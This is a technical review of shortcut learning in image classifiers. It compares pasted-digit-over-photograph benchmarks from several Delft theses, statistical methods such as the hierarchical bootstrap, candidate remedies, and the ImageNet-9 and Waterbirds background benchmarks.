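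Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define a related distinction for any pair of training and test sets. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. Let *z* be a feature that doesn't determine the label, with probability density *p* in training and *q* at test time. Then

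D_div = ½ ∫_S |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ_*y* |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)| d*z*

where S contains the features found in only one set and T those found in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

If *z* is the identity of the photograph, a seen-shuffle test in which no digit keeps its own set has D_div = 0 and D_cor = 1. Redrawing the backgrounds at random lowers D_cor to 0.9. The unseen-background test has D_div = 1 and D_cor = 0, although a network that relied on the photographs loses its cue there too. Ye and colleagues' measures describe how the data changed, and they can't divide a particular network's errors between the two causes. (In practice they estimate the shifts from features that a network has learned, which new and old photographs can share, so measured values would be less extreme.)

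To divide the unseen gap, one can subtract that of the second network suggested earlier, trained on the same photographs assigned to digits at random:

cost of losing the cue ≈ unseen gap of the confounded network − unseen gap of the randomly paired network

If the two gaps were 50 and 4 points, about 46 points would come from losing the cue. The subtraction is approximate because the two networks have learned different features and may differ in how sensitive they are to new pictures.

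Hidayat's results at N = 4 depend heavily on the choice of test. An ensemble of eight networks, which averages their predicted probabilities, scored 42.1% on the seen-shuffle test and 67.6% on unseen backgrounds, a difference of 25.5 points (95% interval 22.6 to 29.0). Hidayat suggests that a misleading cue may be harder to overcome than a missing one, but warns that the tests aren't directly comparable because the unseen-background test also changes the photographs. The change of photographs probably strengthens this interpretation, because unfamiliar photographs should lower accuracy if they have any effect, and accuracy on them was higher.

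This example shows why a misleading cue does more harm. A network scores each possible digit and predicts the one with the highest score. Suppose the strokes add 3 to the score of the correct digit, a familiar photograph adds 4 to the score of the digit it was linked to, and all other scores are zero. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the following.

| Background | Score of the correct digit | Highest other score | Probability of the correct digit |
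|---|---|---|---|
| From its own set | 7 | 0 | 99% |
| New photograph | 3 | 0 | 69% |
| From another digit's set | 3 | 4 | 24% |

The network has learned enough about digits to classify them correctly on a new photograph. A misleading photograph provides stronger evidence for a wrong answer, and the evidence from the digit has to outweigh it.

This probably also explains why averaging helped much more on new photographs. At N = 4, going from one network to eight raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6% on new photographs, but only from 37.5% to 42.1% on the seen-shuffle test. All eight networks trained on the same pairings, so a misleading photograph biases them all towards the same wrong digit. A new photograph is more likely to bias them towards different digits, and averaging can cancel those errors.

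Park and colleagues found a similar pattern on photographs of objects. When the texture had been perfectly predictive in training, the probes' accuracy at test time was 11.4% with a misleading texture and 35.6% with the texture removed. Part of that 24-point difference arises because the texture makes the object harder to see. When the texture had been uninformative in training, removing it at test time raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.9%. This 9-point gain is a rough estimate of the visibility effect, which leaves about 15 points for the misleading signal.

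### Sorting the errors at N = 8

Hidayat's main result is for N = 8, where both accuracy and the follow rate are available for the seen-shuffle test.

| | Accuracy | Error rate | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.3% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of eight | 88.4% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

The ensemble's follow rate is higher than its error rate. This would be impossible if every image had a background from the wrong class, because every prediction that followed the background would then be an error. Accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the images count towards both, which means they kept a background from their own class.

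Hidayat's poster describes the result as a "wrong label mapping", which suggests, as the thesis does, that no class kept its own set. The published rates show that at least one class did.

Hidayat doesn't sort the errors by cause, so the following breakdown is a new calculation from the thesis's published averages. It assumes that the single network and the ensemble both classified every own-background image correctly, which is plausible given their high in-distribution accuracy. Subtracting the share of those images, *k*, from the follow rate then leaves the errors in which the prediction matched the background.

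If *k* is 10%, the average for a random permutation, then 16.9 of the single network's 28.7 percentage points of error followed the background, or 59%. For the ensemble, it was 6.3 of 11.6 points, or 54%. The ensemble made far fewer errors, but a similar share of them followed the background. Correcting for errors that match the background's class by chance lowers both shares by five or six points.

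That conclusion depends heavily on *k*. If each of Hidayat's five datasets had its own random permutation, values of 6% or 14% would be unremarkable.

| Images that kept their own class's background | Share of errors that follow the background, one network | Share of errors that follow the background, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (the minimum) | 77% | 100% |
| 6% | 73% | 89% |
| 10% | 59% | 54% |
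| 14% | 45% | 20% |

The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the background causes a larger or smaller share of the ensemble's remaining errors than of the single network's. The change in the number of errors is more certain, because *k* cancels when one follow rate is subtracted from the other. Errors that follow the background fell by 10.6 points and all other errors by 6.5, so about 62% of the ensemble's gain came from following the background less often.

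Shares of errors have a more general weakness, because a ratio doesn't show the size of the numbers behind it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a popular score for whether networks prefer shape or texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%, though the second uses both cues far more. Likewise, "54% of errors" could describe a network that is wrong on a tenth of the images or on nearly all of them, so the share should be reported with the error rate.

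Even a correct follow rate for an ensemble describes only its averaged prediction. Hidayat notes that the fall from 26.9% to 16.3% doesn't show whether the individual networks rely less on the background or whether averaging cancels their disagreements. Hidayat trained the members independently and in the same way as the single network, so cancellation seems more likely.

The N = 4 comparison needs the same correction. If a tenth of the seen-shuffle images kept their own class's background and the ensemble classified them all correctly, its accuracy on the mismatched images was about 36%, not 42.1%. The accuracy gap between misleading and missing cues would then be larger than the published 25.5 points.

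### Varying the dataset and the training run

The ensemble's gain at N = 8 is 17.1 points, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 26.8. Nearly all of this width comes from two random seeds. The dataset seed determines which 80 photographs are in the benchmark and which digit each one is assigned to. The training seed determines the network's starting weights and usually the order of the training images. The choice of test images adds very little, because Hidayat's balanced test set has 8,920 of them, so an accuracy near 71% has a standard error of only half a point in a single run.

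In-distribution accuracy doesn't reveal this variation. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition runs that differed only in their training seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on in-distribution recordings. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run that had done best in distribution did worst. Confounded benchmarks can have the same problem, because a run can get nearly 100% in distribution by using either the digit or the background.

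Hidayat generated five datasets and trained four times on each, for 20 runs per setting. These runs are not 20 independent results, since four share each set of photographs. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a variance formula for nested experiments like this. With D datasets, T training runs on each and *n* test images per run, it becomes

Var(mean accuracy) = σ²_data/D + σ²_train/(DT) + σ²_image/(DT*n*)

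If accuracy varies by a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets and 8 points between training runs on the same dataset, the standard error of the mean is about 4.8 points with Hidayat's numbers of datasets and runs. Pooling all 178,400 predictions and treating them as independent would give 0.11 points, which is over 40 times too small. Training 40 times on each dataset instead of four would reduce the correct standard error only to 4.5 points, but doubling the number of datasets would reduce it to 3.4.

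The hierarchical bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula, by resampling the results in the same nested way:

1. Draw five datasets at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each dataset drawn, draw four of its training runs, again with replacement.
3. Average the 20 results. To compare two methods, average the differences between them, keeping results from the same dataset and run together.
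4. Repeat this many times (Hidayat uses 2,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Ignoring the nesting can make a test show differences that don't exist. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, simulated recordings of many neurons from each of several subjects. Tests that treated every neuron as independent had a false-positive rate above 45%, instead of the intended 5%. The hierarchical bootstrap kept to the intended rate.

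Leaving only the training seeds out of the resampling can also change a conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of learning from long observational records, the interval for one effect was +0.0004 to +0.0075 when the analysis averaged over training seeds first. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

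Five datasets are a small sample for any bootstrap. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated classifiers tested on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people. With fewer than 20 people, nominal 95% intervals that resampled only the people contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling both people and texts did better, with coverage reaching 94.7% for 20 people after a small correction for extreme scores.

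Hidayat resamples both levels, but the interval may still be too narrow. If nearly all the variation came from the datasets, a *t* interval based on five values would run from about 3 to 32 points. The gain would still be positive, but its size would be very uncertain. Nouwens used ten datasets, which is better, but the shaded bands in that thesis show one standard deviation, not a confidence interval. With ten independent values, the standard error of the mean is about a third of the standard deviation.

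### What a zero gap fails to show

A network that guesses at random is right 10% of the time on every test, so its error gap is zero. Its low in-distribution accuracy makes this case easy to catch, but others are harder.

Hidayat points out that a network can use the background without predicting the background's class. Suppose a sloppy 4 looks almost as much like a 9 as a 4, and the photograph behind it belongs to the 1s but resembles one of the 9s' photographs. That resemblance could lead the network to answer 9. The background would have caused the error, but the error wouldn't count towards the follow rate because the background's class is 1.

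The background can also affect the network's scores without changing the predicted digit. In the earlier example, the strokes contributed 3 and the photograph 4. If clearer strokes contributed 6, the correct digit would win by 10 to 0 on its own background and by 6 to 4 on a misleading one. A test of such digits would show no error gap and a follow rate of zero, even though the probability of the correct digit would fall from over 99.9% to 87%. The same network would fail on a misleading background if the digit were fainter and its strokes contributed only 3.

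Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this hidden influence directly:

Δ(*x*) = *z_c*(*x*) − *z_c*(*x* without the cue)

where *c* is the class predicted for the original image *x* and *z_c* is the score of that class. A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction, whether or not removing it changes the label. On Waterbirds they keep the bird and remove or replace only the background. Pasted digits suit this method well, since the maker can put exactly the same strokes on a photograph from the digit's own set and on one from another set. In the example with clear strokes, the score of the correct digit would fall from 10 to 6, which reveals the photograph's contribution of 4 even though the network gets both images right.

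## Comparing models and training methods on digits over CIFAR-10

All four Delft theses train a LeNet on digits over photographs and vary N, the number of photographs per digit class. As N grows, the network switches from relying on the background to relying on the digit. Models and training methods differ mainly in the value of N at which this switch happens.

In Nouwens's experiments, accuracy on new photographs rises from 15% at N = 1 to about 80% at N = 32, and at N = 64 it nearly matches in-distribution accuracy, which is near 100% throughout. Cazacu's baseline shows the same pattern. In almost every run, its training loss was close to zero by the third epoch.

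Hidayat tested a single LeNet on shuffled training photographs. With squared error as the loss, its accuracy was 37.5% at N = 4, 71.3% at N = 8, and above 91% at every tested value from N = 32 up.

These curves come from different training recipes:

| Thesis | Digits | Loss | Optimiser and learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens | Blended, in black, white or magenta | Cross-entropy | Adam, 0.001 | 10 |
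| Cazacu | Black silhouette | Cross-entropy | Adam, mostly 0.005 | 10 |
| Hidayat | Black silhouette | Squared error, or cross-entropy | SGD with momentum, 1.0 | 30 |
| Bakker | Multiplied by the photograph | Cross-entropy | Adam | 10, or 100 in one experiment |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate, while Adam also rescales the step for each weight, so the table's learning rates for the two optimisers aren't directly comparable. Training settings are mostly the same within a thesis but differ between theses. With cross-entropy at N = 32, Hidayat's LeNet scores above 90%, while Nouwens's scores about 80% on black digits. The difference could come from the optimiser, the number of epochs, how the digits were drawn or the choice of test.

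### Squared error and cross-entropy

Squared error compares the network's ten outputs with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. With LeNet, it beat cross-entropy by 33.1 points at N = 8 (95% interval 25.0 to 40.3) but trailed it by 2.7 points at N = 64.

With squared error, LeNet needs roughly half as many photographs before it starts relying on the digit as it does with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy reaches roughly 38% at N = 8, nearly the same as squared error at N = 4, and it first passes 50% at N = 16, while squared error does so at N = 8. The gap between the two losses is large where the curve is steep, as at N = 8, and very small where it is flat.

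Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin, the correct answer's lead over the others, grows. In a linear classifier this leads to the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This favours a strong shortcut, because a small weight on a large input produces a large score. In their example the true feature always matched the label, while a shortcut ten times as large matched it 90% of the time. The classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples, using noise to memorise the exceptions, but scored under 40% when the shortcut matched only 10% of the time.

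They prove that a linear classifier with equal margins on all these examples would use only the true feature, and they propose losses that rise again when a margin gets too large. Squared error on raw outputs behaves similarly, since outputs of 3 and −1 give the same loss when the target is 1.

I doubt that this explains Hidayat's result, though. The argument only applies if some training images are exceptions to the shortcut, and Hidayat's training data have none. A network that uses only the background could give all 54,210 training images the same margin.

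The two losses also differ in the size of their training steps. When squared error is averaged over the ten outputs, as is usual, its correction for a given output error is one-fifth as large as cross-entropy's. Hidayat used a learning rate of 1.0 for both. Tuning the rate for each loss would show how much of the gap is due to the loss itself.

### Do larger networks memorise more photographs?

Hidayat also trained two wide residual networks, which are deep convolutional networks where each block adds its output to its input. The first number in their names is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier, with 1 meaning no widening. All the accuracies below are for single networks trained with squared error and tested on shuffled photographs.

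| Network | Weights | Accuracy at N = 8 | Smallest N above 50% | Smallest N above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 71.3% | 8 | 32 |
| WRN-16-1 | 175,000 | 13.0% | 16 | 64 |
| WRN-28-1 | 369,000 | 26.6% | 16 | 32 |

Hidayat considers these results consistent with the lookup-table idea that a network with more capacity keeps using the background at larger N. The thesis limits this claim to its own benchmark and training recipe, but the results fit it poorly even there. WRN-28-1 has twice as many weights as WRN-16-1, yet its accuracy at N = 8 is twice as high, and it passes 90% at half the N.

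LeNet differs from the other two in more than size. A wide residual network normally averages each of its final features over the whole image before classifying. This averaging may work better for recognising the overall colours of a photograph than the position of a stroke.

All three networks also shared one constant learning rate of 1.0, about ten times the usual starting rate for wide residual networks, which probably affected the comparison. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates made networks rely less on shortcuts across many architectures and datasets, including stacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They stress the role of confident mistakes on training images that contradict the shortcut. Hidayat's data contain no such images, so the effect may not carry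 over. A rate that is too high for an architecture can also stop it from learning.

Something like that seems to have happened to WRN-16-1. Hidayat's filter, which drops results with in-distribution accuracy below 90%, removed none of the 20 WRN-16-1 results at N = 8, but 6 at N = 16, 9 at N = 32 and 10 at N = 64. For WRN-28-1 it removed one in ten at each N from 8 upwards. The filter therefore hardly affects the comparison at N = 8, but WRN-16-1's figures at larger N describe only the runs that trained successfully.

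These failures are hard to reconcile with the memorisation explanation, because a network with spare capacity should have fitted the training task at N = 64 using one cue or the other. Perhaps the recipe made WRN-16-1 hard to train, and a network that trains badly learns only the easiest cue.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports a case where more capacity helped. Its models had to predict whether the sum of a number sequence was odd or even, and could use the parity of the largest number as a shortcut. Raising the share of training examples that fit the shortcut from 50% to 90% made models much more likely to learn the real rule, but only if they were large enough. The paper's hypothesis is that examples the shortcut already explains soon stop producing gradients, so the models then learn mainly from the exceptions. This task is very different from image classification, and the Delft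 data contain no such exceptions, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models always rely more on shortcuts.

A better test would be to widen one architecture in steps, tune the learning rate at each width, and measure how many photographs without digits each version can memorise.

### Digit colour

Nouwens trained the same LeNet with the same settings on black, white and magenta digits. At N = 32, accuracy on new photographs was about 80% for black and white digits and already close to in-distribution accuracy for magenta digits.

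The digit predicts the label equally well in every colour, but its colour changes how easily the network can pick it out. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability, and reports that altering the availability of features in naturalistic images shifts what vision models rely on, beyond what the features' predictive value would justify. Colour could likewise be changing how much the network relies on the digit here. Another explanation is that magenta is just easier to find on an unfamiliar photograph, which running the seen-shuffle test in all three colours would help to rule out.

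So a benchmark with N = 32 can be hard or nearly solved, depending on the ink.

### Averaging several networks

Many standard remedies for shortcuts give extra weight to training images that contradict the shortcut, but at a shortcut strength of 1.0 the training set has none. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed the birds on unusual backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set. The worst-group accuracy of GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. This was lower than the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, which fell to 33.4%.

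The paper's own method cuts out the foregrounds and pastes them onto other backgrounds, and it still works without those images. With pasted digits, this would amount to assigning the background photographs at random. It would work well for someone who knows that the background is irrelevant, but it removes the shortcut from the data instead of testing whether a training method can prevent a model from using it.

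Deep ensembles need neither counterexamples nor background labels. On shuffled photographs, Hidayat's ensemble of eight LeNets gained 17.1 points at N = 8, mostly from adding the second network. The gains were small at N = 4 and at N = 32 and above, and could be negative at very small N. On new photographs, the largest gain was 21.9 points (95% interval 12.0 to 30.8), at N = 4.

Averaging the networks helps most at intermediate N, where some training runs rely on the background much more than others. At very small N, all the networks make the same errors, which averaging can't cancel, and at large N there are few errors left to correct. Hidayat's check on random subsets of the eight networks is consistent with this, because the choice of members also mattered most at intermediate N.

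The benefit depends on the rest of the training setup and was much smaller with cross-entropy. A pair of WRN-16-1 networks gained at most 2.5 points over a single one, and the interval included zero. At N = 16, a single WRN-28-1 beat that pair by 25.4 points (7.4 to 42.5) with about the same total number of weights. Given the trouble with training WRN-16-1, I wouldn't conclude that one large network is generally better than two small ones.

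### Learned masks

Nouwens placed three small convolutional layers in front of LeNet. They output a value *m* between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the network then sees

masked pixel = *m* × (*x* + *c*)

where *x* is the original pixel and *c* is a constant fixed in advance. The layers add only 0.9% to the number of weights and have no loss of their own. They train along with the classifier, which could in principle learn to set *m* near 0 on the background and near 1 on the digit.

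Whether this helped depended on the constant and the digit's colour. The table gives the pixel values before the mask multiplies them, for a background pixel of 0.6.

| *c* | Black digit | White digit | Background | Effect with black digits | Effect with white digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | Gain | Little or none |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Gain | Gain |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | None | Gain |
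| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | None | Gain |

Nouwens explains that with *c* = 0, a black digit stays at 0 under any mask, and darkening the background only hides the digit. The learned masks fit this explanation because they were close to 1 everywhere, which leaves the image almost unchanged.

It doesn't explain the failure at *c* = 1, where a mask could keep a black digit at 1 and set the background to 0. In every row, the mask helped when the shifted digit was further from zero than the background, and not otherwise. Perhaps a mask that keeps large values and suppresses small ones is the easiest kind to learn.

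The magenta results were less clear, partly because the baseline left so little room for improvement. Only *c* = 1 gave a significant gain.

The results also depended on N. On black digits, the successful masks beat the baseline only above N = 8. The masks Nouwens shows for N up to 4 pick out random details, while those for N = 8 and above show the digit clearly, except with *c* = 0. Training a mask only through the classification loss does not push it to remove the background while the background is what keeps that loss low.

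### Noise during training

Nouwens also tried replacing random pixels with noise or mixing noise into them, only during training and with new noise each epoch. At N = 16, Nouwens tested every combination of ten noise intensities and ten shares of affected pixels on five datasets. For most combinations, accuracy on new photographs stayed within one standard deviation of the baseline. It rose only at 100% intensity, when noise replaced the affected pixels.

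Replacing 80% of the pixels with noise gave higher accuracy than the baseline on new photographs. About 205 of each image's 1,024 pixels remain, which is probably enough to distinguish the 160 photographs at N = 16. So the noise makes the background harder to use without removing the cue. Nouwens compared the noise to dropout, which takes less compute, but didn't combine the noise with the masks.

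### Pulling images together or pushing them apart

Bakker and Cazacu each added a second loss on the embedding, the list of values in the network's second-to-last layer, but the two losses pushed it in opposite directions.

Bakker's similarity loss pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label by penalizing the sum of their squared distances from the class's average embedding. A weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to cross-entropy. With λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and five random seeds, the results overlapped with the baseline. They still overlapped after 100 epochs, though Bakker's poster, *Improving number recognition for neural networks*, reports that longer training made the similarity-loss network worse. Extreme values of λ lowered accuracy. Five seeds could easily miss a modest effect, so these results are mainly evidence against a large benefit.

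Bakker attributes this to the loss also pulling together images that share a background, and suggests comparing only images with different backgrounds. I don't think that would be enough, because a network that relies on the background can still satisfy the similarity loss perfectly by mapping all eight photographs behind the 3s to a single point. Ruling this out would require placing the same photographs behind digits of different classes.

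Another experiment dropped cross-entropy, and accuracy stayed at 10%. The similarity loss stops at the second-to-last layer, so the final layer, which chooses the digit, was never trained. Bakker suspects poor initial weights, but no choice of initial weights would have fixed this.

Cazacu's dissimilarity loss pushes apart images that share both a digit and a photograph:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (average cosine similarity of such pairs)

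Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two images of a 3 on the same ship photograph differ only in the handwriting, so the network has to represent something about the strokes to separate them. It could use slant or thickness, so it may not learn features that identify the digit.

In Cazacu's poster, the extra loss with λ = 1.25 noticeably improved accuracy on new photographs at N = 4, 8 and 16. It had little effect at N = 1 and 2, and slightly reduced accuracy above N = 32. Cazacu attributes the reduction to interference with cross-entropy, which trains the model to group images of the same digit. The number of usable pairs may also matter. A batch of 64 images contains 2,016 pairs, of which about 202 share a photograph at N = 1, 25 at N = 8 and 3 at N = 64, so the extra loss is a very noisy signal at large N.

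Some runs with the method never learned the task, ending with in-distribution accuracy below 20%. The share of failed runs grew with λ. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 made these failures less common.

It also needs to know which images share a background. When Cazacu pushed apart all images of the same digit, accuracy on new photographs dropped severely. A compromise penalised only same-digit pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.999, on the assumption that such pairs usually share a photograph. This gave a smaller gain than the original at intermediate N and slightly lowered accuracy at small N, but outperformed the original at the largest N. No single threshold worked well at every N for separating pairs that shared a photograph from pairs that didn't.

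### Test a remedy over a range of N

Dissimilarity loss appears useless at N = 1, helpful at N = 8 and harmful at N = 64. Ensembles and masks also show little effect at one end of the range, so a result at a single N depends as much on the choice of N as on the remedy.

The right range of N depends on the training recipe. At N = 8, Hidayat's LeNet has a baseline accuracy of 71% with squared error and about 38% with cross-entropy, so the two losses give quite different conditions for testing a remedy at the same N. It is safer to run the baseline first and choose values of N where its accuracy is near chance, where it changes steeply with N, and where it is near its ceiling, with several values in the steep region.

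The whole curve also shows whether a remedy shifts the curve or makes it steeper. Interpolation between N = 4 and N = 8 on a log scale puts the 50% point at about N = 5.2 for Hidayat's single network and about N = 4.5 for the ensemble of eight. So the ensemble's 17-point gain at N = 8 comes mostly from a steeper curve, and hardly from an earlier start. Switching from cross-entropy to squared error shifts the whole middle of the curve by about a factor of two in N.

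Comparisons also need to cover a range of shortcut strengths. Dembinsky and colleagues tested training methods that use a mask of the clothing item, and found little or no gain when the background was unrelated to the label or only weakly linked to it. The clearest gains came when the link was strong. Training on views with the background removed helped most, though the researchers chose each method's weight by its accuracy on the shifted test. Even in their strongest setting, 5% of images didn't follow the rule linking background to label, which may be why they saw no collapse there like the one at N = 1.

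These results can't be used to rank the Delft remedies, because ensembles did best with squared error and SGD, dissimilarity loss with cross-entropy and Adam, and masks with blended digits and a lower learning rate. Ranking them would require testing each remedy on the same images against the same baseline, with equal tuning and over the full range of N.

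## Repeating the test with photographs of real objects

Unlike an MNIST digit, a dog in a photograph doesn't come with a mask. To put the dog on another background, someone has to decide which pixels belong to it, cut them out, and fill or cover the hole.

Each of these steps can leak information. A loose outline includes some of the old background, such as the grass between a dog's legs, while a tight one can leave part of the dog, such as an ear, in the background picture. Removing the object also leaves a hole of the same size and often the same shape, which can still reveal what the object was. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a network that correctly labelled patches of an empty web as "spider web" but switched to "garden spider" when the researchers covered part of the web with the mask they had used to hide a spider. This is a single image, but it shows that the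 mask itself can act as a cue.

Pasted objects also tend to have rough edges and the wrong lighting. If accuracy is lower on pasted images than on untouched photographs, the pasting itself may be the cause. It is safer to compare two pasted images that differ only in whether the background suits the object.

### ImageNet-9 and its background gap

Xiao and colleagues built their benchmark around that comparison in 2020. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and proceeded as follows:

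1. Merge related ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.
2. Keep only photographs with exactly one bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is.
3. Trace the object inside the box with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates a foreground from its surroundings.
4. Check the test images by hand, and remove those where the cut-out missed the object or kept a lot of background.
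5. Recombine the parts into the versions below.

| Version | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
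| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of any class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in the list |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. It was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, appears in both groups:

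| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Only-BG-T | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The first network loses 20.7 points on Mixed-Rand, but it also loses 6.4 points on the Mixed-Same control, where the new background suits the object. The 14.3-point difference slightly understates the effect of a mismatched background, because about a ninth of the Mixed-Rand images get a background from their own class by chance. Correcting for that raises the difference to about 16 points.

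The ImageNet-trained network's gap is less than half as large, but it recognises objects on random backgrounds hardly any better. Its gap is smaller mainly because a suitable background helps it less. Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why but didn't succeed. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training images made no noticeable difference.

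They also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from the rectangular hole where the object had been, because a network trained only on objects over black still got about 23% on the background-only images, presumably by using the size of the rectangle. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) ran a similar test on eight agricultural datasets with four convolutional networks. For several of the datasets, the networks could still predict the label from patches that were mostly background, even after the researchers allowed for unequal class sizes. The paper does not identify what in those patches the networks used.

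In the best-known result from ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the foregrounds had at least one background that led the classifier to predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because each foreground was tested on a large pool of backgrounds and a single failure was enough to count. With one random background per object, the ResNet-50 above was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some backgrounds were much more effective than others, and the strongest insect background led the classifier to label about half of the non-insect objects as insects.

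They also claim that networks require the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted images that a network classified correctly in the original but misclassified when the object was placed on a random background. That count includes errors caused by rough edges around the object or by a misleading new background, so "require" is too strong.

Training on Mixed-Rand images raised accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. It lowered accuracy somewhat on the original photographs, where the background helps identify the object. All of these scores are for networks from 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

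### Waterbirds: a 95% link and four groups

ImageNet-9 measures links between objects and backgrounds that were already present in a collection of photographs. For Waterbirds, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set the link themselves, as the makers of pasted-digit benchmarks do. They used bird photographs that came with pixel-level masks, so they didn't need an algorithm to find the outlines. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, then pasted each bird onto a photograph of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

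In training, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. The 4,795 training images fall into four very unequal groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the sets this way so the rare groups would have enough images for a stable estimate. They acknowledge that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training set.

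The reported average accuracy is easy to misread because it weights the accuracy in each of the four test groups by that group's share of the training set. The two rare groups together make up 5% of that set, so a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares ordinary training with their method, GroupDRO. Each cell gives the average test accuracy, followed by the worst-group test accuracy.

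| Training | Ordinary | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 epochs | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Stopped after one epoch | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

The averages stay within five points of each other, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 86.0%. With standard settings, the network fits every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so GroupDRO has no high-loss group to prioritize. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the perfect fit, and the two methods then differ in which images they fit poorly. Ordinary training fits the rare groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO does no better than ordinary training when the network fits everything. That holds for their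 other two datasets, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher.

### Networks that can see the bird but follow the background

A low worst-group score might mean that the network never learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds at three shortcut strengths, then testing it on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

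| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The stronger the link between bird type and background in the training images, the worse the network does on misleading backgrounds, but its accuracy on grey backgrounds hardly changes. Even the network that never saw a mismatched bird in training could therefore tell the two types apart. The network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the earlier explanation of why a misleading background does more harm than a missing one, which assumed that the two scores add.

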